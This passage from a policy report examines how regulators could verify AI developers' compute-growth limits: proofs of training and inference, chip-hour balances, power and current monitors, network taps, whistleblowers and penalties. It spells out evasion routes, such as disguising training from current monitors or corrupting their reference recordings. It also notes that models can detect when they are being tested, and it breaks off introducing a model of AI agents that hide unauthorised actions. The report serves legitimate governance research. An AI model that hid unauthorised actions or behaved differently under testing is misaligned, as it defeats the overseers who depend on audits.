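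### Zero-knowledge training records

To re-run a segment, the auditor needs the weights and data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposed using a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of these files. It would later load the files themselves into the cluster, which would check them against the hashes and report whether the re-run had succeeded.

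Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might make sharing the files unnecessary. For example, a developer could prove that it carried out a training step correctly without revealing the weights. Earlier methods were far too slow for frontier models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

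Their June 2026 proposal avoids most of this cost by proving only small random samples of the work:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor chooses random examples from the dataset. The developer trains for one step on them from the starting weights and proves that it did so correctly. This is the "genesis proof".
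3. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step and add the hashes to a chain. A device belonging to the auditor separately hashes the traffic between machines, so that not all the evidence comes from the developer.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes it, and only then reveals which steps and values to check.
5. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the results match the chain.

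The same formula applies to sampling values within a step. If 1% of a step's values are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 of them at random has a 10^−20 chance of missing the error.

A running counter makes the proposal especially relevant to compute limits. Each proof adds the step's operations to the total so far:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t.

The proof fails if F(t) exceeds a maximum the developer declared at the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed the proof for fixed thresholds. Under a growth limit, the auditor would have to add up the counters from all the developer's runs that year, including abandoned ones.

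The genesis proof shows that training began from the weights the developer committed to. It does not by itself show that those weights were random rather than taken from an earlier model. An auditor could check this using the random seed in the lineage record if, as Shavit suggested, developers had to generate their starting weights with a publicly known program. If a run starts from an earlier model, the auditor could match its starting hash to the final hash of the earlier run and then combine the two counters.

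Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. The system does not exist yet, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training for a model with at least a million weights, which nobody has done. If they fail, they would have to redesign the method.

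The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only part of their network for each token. Even a successful prototype might therefore cover only part of a frontier developer's ledger.

### FlashProve and proofs of inference

Proofs of inference are more developed. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that generates a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer first commits to the model's weights, then proves that each reply came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

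Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 could then prove about 110 tokens a second. Proving a reply took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that each request can have at most 1,024 tokens.

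Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the normal computing time, which makes proving every reply impractical for any company. But an auditor might need only a sample. If a developer has committed to a log of its replies and 1% of them are false, an auditor who picks 300 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one false reply. If each proof covers 1,024 tokens, proving all 300 would take about 47 minutes on one H100.

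FlashProve would therefore be most useful for ledger entries that list compute as serving customers. If a developer had invented some of the replies in the log to account for chips that were training a model, the developer could not prove that the committed model wrote them. The proofs would not, however, show which chips did the work or whether those chips also did something else.

They might also help check the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, but 1,024 tokens is short for a model that reasons at length. Anthropic does not promise that the paper describing FlashProve, the mathematically checked version and the working code all match, so a regulator would want someone to compare them first.

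Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in verifying inference before verifying training. Inference checks could support a complete pause in training, because the verifier would only need to confirm that the chips were running approved models. Verifying training is harder, but a growth limit needs it because such a limit allows some training to continue.

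*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres. Work on the tools continues, and according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, where Peigné-Lefebvre works, discussed how to prove the amount of compute used in training. Until such proofs exist, a growth limit would have to rely on auditors re-running segments of training inside the company or in a trusted cluster.

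### Protecting archived weights

An archive of checkpoints is also a collection of working models, and a thief would need to copy only one. The final weights in the example take up 0.4 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Some of the models would be recent ones that the company had decided not to release, and others would be early versions without safety training.

Deleting unneeded checkpoints reduces both this risk and the cost of storage. The developer could keep the rest encrypted and offline, divide the decryption key among several people, and open the files only inside a trusted cluster. The regulator should hold only the hashes, since a central archive of every company's weights would be an even more attractive target.

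The archive might have to last a decade or more, so someone who stole an encrypted copy now could wait until the encryption became breakable.

### Signatures that have to outlast their algorithms

Digital signatures can also become unsafe while the records they protect are still in use. A regulator that receives a developer's root would normally sign a dated receipt. Anyone who later broke the signature algorithm could forge a receipt dated 2026 for a ledger written in 2035.

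This concern became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

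The statement named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it which existing signatures are at risk. A regulator setting up a register of commitments now should use the post-quantum standards and publish each root in several places the developer does not control. If copies from 2026 exist in a printed gazette and in the files of three other governments, a forged receipt would not match them, even if its signature looked valid. FlashProve's proofs may be less exposed, since they rely on hash functions, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic considers them secure against quantum computers.

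The regulator would still have to renew old commitments from time to time. If only the signature algorithm is in doubt, the regulator can re-sign the old root with a newer algorithm. If the hash function is in doubt, someone might be able to construct a different file with the same hash, so the developer has to hash all the original files again with a new function and submit the new root alongside the old one. Both renewals must happen before the old algorithm fails. A developer cannot re-hash checkpoints it has deleted, which is another reason to limit how much it may delete.

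## Checking that no compute is missing from the ledger

Re-running segments can show that recorded training took place, but it cannot reveal training that nobody recorded. To look for that, an auditor can start from the chips. They can work for only so many hours in a year, and the ledger should account for all of those hours. Whatever is left over is unexplained compute:

unexplained compute = chips held × hours − logged work − verified idle time.

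Current laws include no such check. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post about measuring training runs from readings taken at the chip, points out that these laws rely on developers' own FLOP figures.

### A worked balance

Suppose a developer holds the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for a full year of 8,760 hours:

| Item | Million H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 × 8,760) | 876 |
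| Logged work | 810 |
| Verified idle time | 40 |
| Unexplained | 26 |

About 3% of the chip time is unexplained, which is what roughly 3,000 chips could supply by running all year. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, it leaves room for a training run of

26 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor could therefore rule out a separate hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but not the possibility that the developer had used the missing hours to continue training a model declared at 7 × 10^25 FLOP, taking it past the same 10^26 threshold.

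A growth limit on total compute is more sensitive to the gap. Suppose the verified total for last year was 520 million hours and the limit is 1.58. Growth is 1.56, within the limit, if the chips were idle during the unexplained hours, but 1.61, over the limit, if they were working. The balance alone is not enough to determine whether they were idle.

The developer gains by overstating the work in the opening figure, so here the balance tests for invented entries. If last year's ledger for the same chips listed 850 million hours of work and power records showed 40 million idle hours, the total of 890 million would be 14 million more than the chips could have supplied. Some of the figures would have to be wrong, but the cause could be a bad conversion ratio between chip types rather than invented entries.

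Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium much as a shop accounts for its stock. If a finding is ambiguous, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often has the plant take its physical inventory again, which is slow and expensive. A compute auditor cannot take a new inventory of last year's chip-hours.

### Declared and undeclared use

The most detailed framework for this kind of checking also comes from nuclear inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from the IAEA's distinction between declarations that are correct and declarations that are complete, and divided the problem into four parts:

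| What the verifier has to establish | Example of a failure in a compute ledger |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Training listed as serving customers |
| Declared work follows the rules | An honest entry that takes the developer over its limit |
| Declared clusters did no undeclared work | A training run missing from a known data centre's log |
| There are no undeclared clusters | A whole data centre missing from the ledger |

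The balance can detect only undeclared work on declared clusters. If a developer had a secret data centre, its chips would be missing from both sides of the calculation, so the two sides would still match. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat would choose that part.

A cap on the number of chips a company owns needs fewer checks. An inspector only has to establish that the company has no undeclared clusters, since it doesn't matter what the chips do. For the same reason, a limit on the growth of a developer's chip stock would be easier to audit than a limit on the growth of its training compute. But it would also restrict serving customers and safety research, and a developer could still expand training by moving chips from other work.

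Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The sources that rely on people could be used soonest, while the technical ones still need a lot of development before they could resist a determined state. All six are meant to catch activity on the scale of thousands of chips running for months, and Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling may not distinguish small violations from noise. Such methods could therefore miss a 3% gap in one developer's ledger.

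### How feasible the checks are

Scher and Thiergart rated many possible checks in November 2024, with an estimate of how long each would take to prepare. These are rough judgments, and they assume that governments badly want an agreement to work:

| Check | Feasibility | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting and identifying chips | High | Under 1 year |
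| Satellite images of construction | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that prove their rough location by how fast they answer distant servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips or packaging | High | 1–5 years |

These checks help establish where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to verify what known chips were doing, because re-running declared work requires a data centre that both sides trust, and many other methods would be hard to secure against deception by a state. A cap on chip ownership would need only evidence of where the chips are, but a growth limit on compute also needs evidence of what they are doing.

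### Chip registers and cloud bills

The balance starts with the number of chips held, so an error in that number affects every other figure. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, few of them contain AI chips, and several sites can work together on one model, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers at each site against the register.

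New chips would be much easier to register than the millions already in use, which nobody had tracked centrally when Scher and Thiergart wrote. But the first opening figure under a growth limit would depend mostly on those older chips.

For rented chips, the cloud provider's bills are the natural outside record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's compute from its chips, hours and utilisation, add up the customer's jobs, and check the total against the chip-hours they billed. Providers would report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors. A provider that doesn't measure utilisation could use a default value. If the default is 40% and the customer achieves 50%, the report will understate the customer's operations by a fifth, but the hours will still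 be right. An auditor should therefore use the billed hours in the balance and treat the provider's FLOP figure as a rough check.

### Whether a job needed the hours it claims

A balance can close even though work is missing. If an entry claims 11 million chip-hours for a job that took 8 million, the other 3 million look explained. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to look for this with outside sensors:

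- Calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the developer ran it efficiently.
- Estimate the operations performed from physical measurements, and limit how many repeated operations the developer may claim.
- Compare each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce.

The first method can easily accuse an honest developer. In the specimen ledger, a pretraining run that needed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP took 11 million hours on H100s. An auditor who assumed 40% utilisation would calculate

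1.2 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million hours

and treat the other 2.7 million as unexplained, when the developer had only repeated some operations to save memory. If the auditor allowed for a utilisation of 30%, the whole 11 million would be acceptable, but so would the same claim from a developer that had done the job in 8 million. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the work, so this uncertainty could be far larger than the 3% gap in the example.

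### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a trusted meter on the power supply might seem to solve the problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the number format. Even if the verifier can confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range is 1.10 to 2.19. Their upper bound is

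hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E] ÷ r_hidden.

r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each declared operation could have used, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. E is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything other than computing. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

The result depends on what else the verifier can establish. Each row below adds a condition to the ones above it:

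| What the verifier can establish | Most hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| That any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers tested | 7.1% |
| That the chip was in use throughout, not starting cold | 5.9% |

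The first figure exceeds 100% because it is a percentage of capacity in the declared format, and some other formats run faster. It is a worst case that real workloads might never reach, but in test runs Kimpson and colleagues fit in hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy above what an honest run could use. No method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, re-running the declared work leaves the bound at around 100%. Even 5.9% is about twice the gap in the worked balance. The measurements also come from the A100's own energy counter, one chip at a time, and an outside meter on a whole facility would probably be less precise.

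The meter limits hidden work more tightly on idle chips, because the first term in the formula is zero when there are no declared operations. With the same A100 figures, hidden work could then use at most about 26% of capacity, or 5% if it uses as much energy as the language-model layers. In the worked balance, 5% of the 40 million idle hours is only 2 million hours.

An auditor can learn little from the size of a whole site's electricity bill. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish them from other large users of power. The utility would also have to cooperate, and its records would not include power generated on site.

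Fluctuations in a site's power use may be more useful for detecting training than the total amount. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks these fluctuations as they speed up and slow down. It detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective concealment tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale training, that concealment also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, and a developer would have to account for those chip-hours too.

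All the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector. The detector could help an auditor confirm that a cluster listed as serving customers was not training a model, but it does not measure how much training took place.

### Kimpson's test of GPU current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports 23.4 hours of current measurements from one Nvidia H200, taken with a coil clamped around its power cable. At different times, the chip was idle, training a model or running one.

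Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Two that Kimpson cites were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but accuracy could fall to 43% against a disguise the detector had not seen. Kimpson instead used Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording the permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of the chip idling and running a finished model. A separate set of these recordings determined how unusual a five-second window had to be before the detector flagged it.

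The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. It was also tested as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the chip was idle for most of those hours, and the test included less than half an hour of permitted inference, too little to establish a reliable false-alarm rate.

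The method depends on the reference recordings, and Kimpson tested what happens when they are wrong. When the recordings left out all idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. But if the operator had trained a model while the inspector was recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor could miss later training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, detection of one hidden run fell to zero, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works.

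Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and later test the monitor with work known to be training. Some of that work has to be harder to detect than ordinary training. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training with the corrupted threshold, so a test using only ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

This is strong evidence, but only about one chip running a model with 168 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the one in the specimen ledger. Kimpson did not test several chips on one sensor, or an operator who adapted to the detector. False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour.

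A growth limit allows some training. Where training is permitted, the reference has to include it, and the detector might then fail to flag undeclared training. The detector would be most useful on clusters that the ledger lists as idle or serving customers. Even there, an alarm would mean only that the work was undeclared. The monitor also raised an alarm almost constantly when the chip did work unrelated to AI, so inspectors would have to investigate before drawing any conclusion.

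### Network taps with committed records

Chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data, and taps on the cables can record it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to do this without giving the verifier the developer's secrets. The taps hash the traffic as it passes and send the verifier only signed hashes. The developer keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch contained. Later, the verifier picks random stretches, and the developer loads them into an isolated computer. This computer checks the stretches against the hashes and reports only what both sides agreed to disclose.

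A commitment to a cluster's recorded traffic prevents later changes to a record that, unlike the developer's own files, the developer did not write. If the ledger lists the cluster as answering customers on 3 March, the traffic from that day should contain their questions and the model's replies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also aims to show that a cluster ran nothing undeclared.

The draft calls for equipment that fits existing chips and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It also requires guards, cameras and inspections, since a tap can't record traffic on a cable that bypasses it. Baker and colleagues still list designing suitable taps and analyzing what they record among the unsolved problems.

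### Runs split among providers or small sites

A single training run can appear in cloud records as several smaller jobs, under different accounts or at different companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid a reporting rule. They argue that regulators could detect it under five assumptions:

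- fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training;
- providers record the hardware, duration and data traffic of each job;
- providers verify who their customers are;
- providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator;
- the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Providers already collect most of the technical data but share little of it, and an international scheme would need the United States, the EU and China to agree. Seferis and Fist expect evasion to remain possible, but they would be satisfied if it took three years or more, by which time the resulting model would be out of date.

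Splitting a run into smaller jobs matters less under a growth limit on total compute than under a threshold for each run. Ten jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP add 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the developer's total wherever they take place. But the regulator has to know that all ten belong to the same developer, and reports that cover only large jobs might leave them out.

Small private sites are harder to check, because no cloud provider keeps a record of them. MIRI's proposed treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that a training run could still be spread over many unregistered sites, and proposed also requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. In its simulations, the extra rule nearly doubled the cost of such a run and required five times as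 many sites. These figures extrapolate from published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried.

MIRI thinks the operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, because it would have to maintain tens of thousands of sites. To detect it, MIRI would rely on an early count of existing chips, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice. A growth limit would need the same measures, but an evader might need far fewer sites, because hiding a few per cent of a developer's compute would not require a network large enough to train a frontier model from scratch.

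### Why past periods are harder to check

An auditor who doubts this month's balance can install a meter or visit the data centre. For an earlier year, the auditor has only the evidence that somebody collected at the time:

| Evidence about 2026 | Available to an auditor in 2028? |
|---|---|
| Chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills | Yes, if the supplier kept copies, but mostly as totals |
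| Satellite images | Yes, if someone took them, but they do not show what the chips did |
| Staff testimony | Yes, though memories fade and people leave |
| Second-by-second power or current readings | Only if a trusted sensor was in place |
| Hashes of network traffic | Only if taps were in place |
| Inspectors' counts of working and idle chips | Only if inspectors went there |

The surviving records mostly show how much compute a developer could have used. They are much weaker evidence of how long its chips sat idle, which an auditor would need to know to refute an inflated opening figure. If a developer claims in 2028 that its chips were busy 95% of the time in 2026, and nobody measured them, invoices cannot show that the true figure was 80%. An auditor could still expose invented training by re-running segments of it, if the developer kept the checkpoints.

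Kimpson's method is especially hard to apply long after the work was done. In one exploratory check, a detector based on a few minutes of recording flagged 29% of permitted work of the same kind on other days. A reference recorded in 2028, perhaps on different chips, would be a poor guide to normal work in 2026, even if the electrical current readings from that year had survived.

Privacy rules could also remove evidence that an auditor needs. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might protect customers by keeping some sensitive data for only a few days when the checks find nothing wrong. That could be long enough to verify current activity, but an auditor couldn't go back to the deleted data if the opening figure came into question two years later. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing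 it.

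## How a false history would have to be kept up over several periods

Evidence about earlier years weakens over time, but a developer with a false history would also have to keep each new report consistent with the old ones. How hard that is depends on the kind of falsehood. Hiding compute from a growth limit takes more effort every year, but a developer that falsifies its opening figure only has to lie once to benefit permanently.

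### How much extra growth hidden compute allows

Let C(t) be a developer's true compute in year t and u(t) the fraction of it that the developer reports. If reported growth is exactly at the cap g, then

u(t) × C(t) = g × u(t−1) × C(t−1),

and rearranging gives the true growth:

C(t) ÷ C(t−1) = g × u(t−1) ÷ u(t).

If a developer reports the same share of its compute in both years, u cancels out and true growth is g. A developer that has always reported 80% of its compute therefore grows no faster than an honest one that reports the same growth. Under a fixed threshold T, however, reporting 80% is enough to cheat, because a model that used 1.25 × T appears to have used exactly T.

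To keep growing faster than the limit, a developer has to report a smaller fraction each year. If it starts honestly and grows 5% a year faster than allowed, u(t) = 1 ÷ 1.05^t. With a limit of 1.58 and a true opening figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the history looks like this:

| Year | Reported (10^25 FLOP) | True (10^25 FLOP) | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5% |
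| 2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9% |
| 5 | 39 | 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 388 | 632 | 39% |

The amount of hidden compute grows much faster than the hidden share. It equals the output of about 250 H100s at 40% utilisation in the first year, 8,600 in the fifth and 190,000 in the tenth. An auditor could easily mistake a 5% gap for measurement error, but a 22% gap would require a large undeclared cluster or a great deal of mislabelled work.

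Stopping the underreporting is difficult too. If the developer resumed full reporting after year five, u would rise from 0.78 to 1, and the developer's true growth the next year could be at most 1.58 × 0.78 = 1.24. It would have to slow down sharply, keep hiding compute, or publish a restatement that revealed the earlier violations.

A developer could instead exceed the limit only once. If it reports all its compute one year and 80% from the next year on, it can end that second year 25% above the permitted level and then grow at the permitted rate. To keep the extra 25%, it has to go on hiding a fifth of a growing total.

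### Why a false opening figure is worth more

An overstated opening figure makes u(0) greater than 1. In the earlier example, a developer used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 4 × 10^25, so u(0) is 1.14. If all its later reports are true, its compute can grow by a factor of 1.58 × 1.14 = 1.81 in the first year. After that, its compute grows at the normal rate, but each year's allowance stays 14% too high. By year five, the invented 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP adds 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP to the annual allowance.

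The developer would have to hide 12.5% of its total compute every year to get the same advantage. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend much of it on the first year, while the evidence is fresh.

A developer has a similar motive to overstate its compute use after any slow year. Suppose it used 10 units last year and 12 this year, when the limit allowed 15.8. Next year's allowance is 19 units if it reports the truth and 25 if it reports 15.8. Letting developers openly carry unused allowance forward would remove the motive, though it would also permit bigger jumps later.

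The opening figure is least reliable when a developer compiles the records after the limit has been announced. By then, the developer knows what each extra unit is worth, and a commitment comes too late to help. An auditor should give more weight to documents that people made for other reasons at the time of the events they record, such as invoices, tax records and technical reports on released models.

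Checkpoints also help expose a false history. If the developer had to do new training in 2028 to produce a convincing record of 2026, it would have to account for that chip time in the 2028 ledger. The newer chips' results might also not match a re-run on 2026 hardware. If little evidence survives, the regulator should use the low estimate, as for other missing records.

### Checks across periods

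Some false histories are plausible one year at a time and fail only when an auditor puts two years side by side:

| False history | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Last year's ledger closed at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and this year's opens at 4 × 10^25 | Compare the two reports. Any difference needs a published restatement |
| A new model's size and training data imply 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the ledgers show 0.8 × 10^25 | Recalculate the operations needed, and search earlier years for the rest |
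| A parent model "finished" in December 2026 learned from text written in March 2027 | Date the data files, and ask the model about later events |
| A run took place in October 2026 on chips that arrived in January 2027 | Compare the entry with the supplier's delivery and installation records |
| A large run in the base year led to no later model, product or experiment | Trace it forward through the lineage record, and re-run parts of it |
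| Chips drop out of the count between years | Add purchases to the opening count, subtract documented sales and scrapping, and compare |

None of these signs proves fraud on its own. Developers do abandon large runs, for example. But if a developer's ledger lists 30% of its training as abandoned in the base year and 10% in every year since, an auditor should re-run more of the base year's segments. A developer that mislabels work or fails to declare a parent model must likewise repeat the error in every later record that refers to it.

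*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes using outside tests to look for capability gains that the records do not explain, and comparing a company's internal records with the products it releases. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, because nobody can reliably predict capability from inputs and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher was writing about a complete halt, under which any improvement is suspicious. Under a growth limit, models should improve every year, partly through better algorithms, so a gain is even weaker evidence of a violation.

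### Staff, suppliers and auditors

The number of people who would have to keep quiet depends on the lie. Everyone who worked on a hidden training run knows it happened. An invented run has no team, so anyone named as its owner in the ledger could expose it. A few extra hours added to the record of a real run are harder to notice, and perhaps only the people who keep the data-centre logs would see them.

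Many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts leave out most of the suppliers and construction workers. But a researcher who knows about a run may not know whether the ledger includes it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet the verifiers regularly in person. For a compute ledger, each team could check the entries for its own jobs.

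Secrets also get harder to keep over time. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, a secret that 20 people share has about a 13% chance of lasting five years. With five people, the chance is about 60%. The 2% rate is invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows why the main weakness of relying on witnesses is that a small, carefully chosen group may keep the secret. Staff turnover makes this harder for the developer, since replacements have to learn the secret and the people who left still know it.

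Evidence from ordinary fraud is mixed. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that tips exposed 43% of frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Financial statement fraud, the closest match to a false ledger, lasted a median of 24 months, twice the median for all frauds. Only 5% of all frauds lasted more than five years.

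However, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two, or at least three, so extra accomplices did not obviously lead to earlier detection. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight for those by ordinary employees. The study covers only detected frauds, and the employer was the victim in most of them. Employees may be slower to report a false ledger that benefits the company and raises the value of their shares.

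Outside companies would often have to take part too. A cloud provider that helped a customer inflate its 2026 hours would need matching invoices, and would then have to either record revenue it never received or leave a gap in its own accounts. To help hide compute, it would have to omit real revenue from those accounts. Baker and colleagues note that forging financial documents is harder when whistleblowers might speak up.

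Auditors can be careless or corrupt too, as the firms that signed off carbon reports in China were. AI Futures Project thinks bribery would be easier to catch under a clear-cut compute rule than under one that relies on an official's judgment of how risky a company is. Scher mentions resident inspectors, whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Under a growth limit, resident inspectors would have the advantage of remembering the previous year, but they might become too friendly with the company, so the regulator should rotate them.

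Automation will reduce the number of witnesses. If AI agents run the experiments and keep the logs, a few executives and technicians might be enough to keep up a false history. Baker and colleagues suggest training such agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be witnesses.

### Whistleblower protection and penalties

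The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government also imposed harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors inside the company. American law does not yet provide the protection or the penalties.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no single federal law protects whistleblowers. Most protections for private-sector staff cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger. A version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill would cover contractors too. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

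California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. It is not clear that a ledger that is 5% wrong would meet that threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. That would be a serious gap for compute records, since contractors may install the chips and know when they arrived. Unlike a voluntary limit, a statutory growth limit would make a false ledger illegal, which would help because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations.

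Scher would also have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement of compliance. This requirement is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements. Signatures are easy to collect, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would at least stop executives from later blaming a subordinate for false records.

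How large penalties have to be depends on how often auditors look. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the standard calculation. If a cheat gains G when it escapes and loses R when caught, and the chance of being caught is p, honesty pays when

p ≥ G ÷ (G + R).

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least 19 times if it is 5%. If the cheat can secretly repeat the random draw up to five times until it gets a favourable one, and each draw has a 10% chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. This is another reason to accept only one ledger per period and to draw only once.

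SB 53 is far below this level. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It would therefore cover compute figures only if they were part of that framework. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). At a 10% chance of detection, one such fine would deter a false statement that gained the company up to about $111,000. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about a minute and a half at its third-quarter rate.

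Small fines also mean small rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. At the same rates, a $1 million fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

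A false history gives auditors several chances to detect it. If the audits are independent, a 10% chance of detection each year becomes 41% over five years and 65% over ten. But the audits often won't be independent. If the missing compute is in a data centre that the auditors don't know about, ten audits of the known sites may be little better than one.

### When rare random audits are enough

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, add concealment to this calculation. In their model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and also decides how much effort to put into hiding the latter. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

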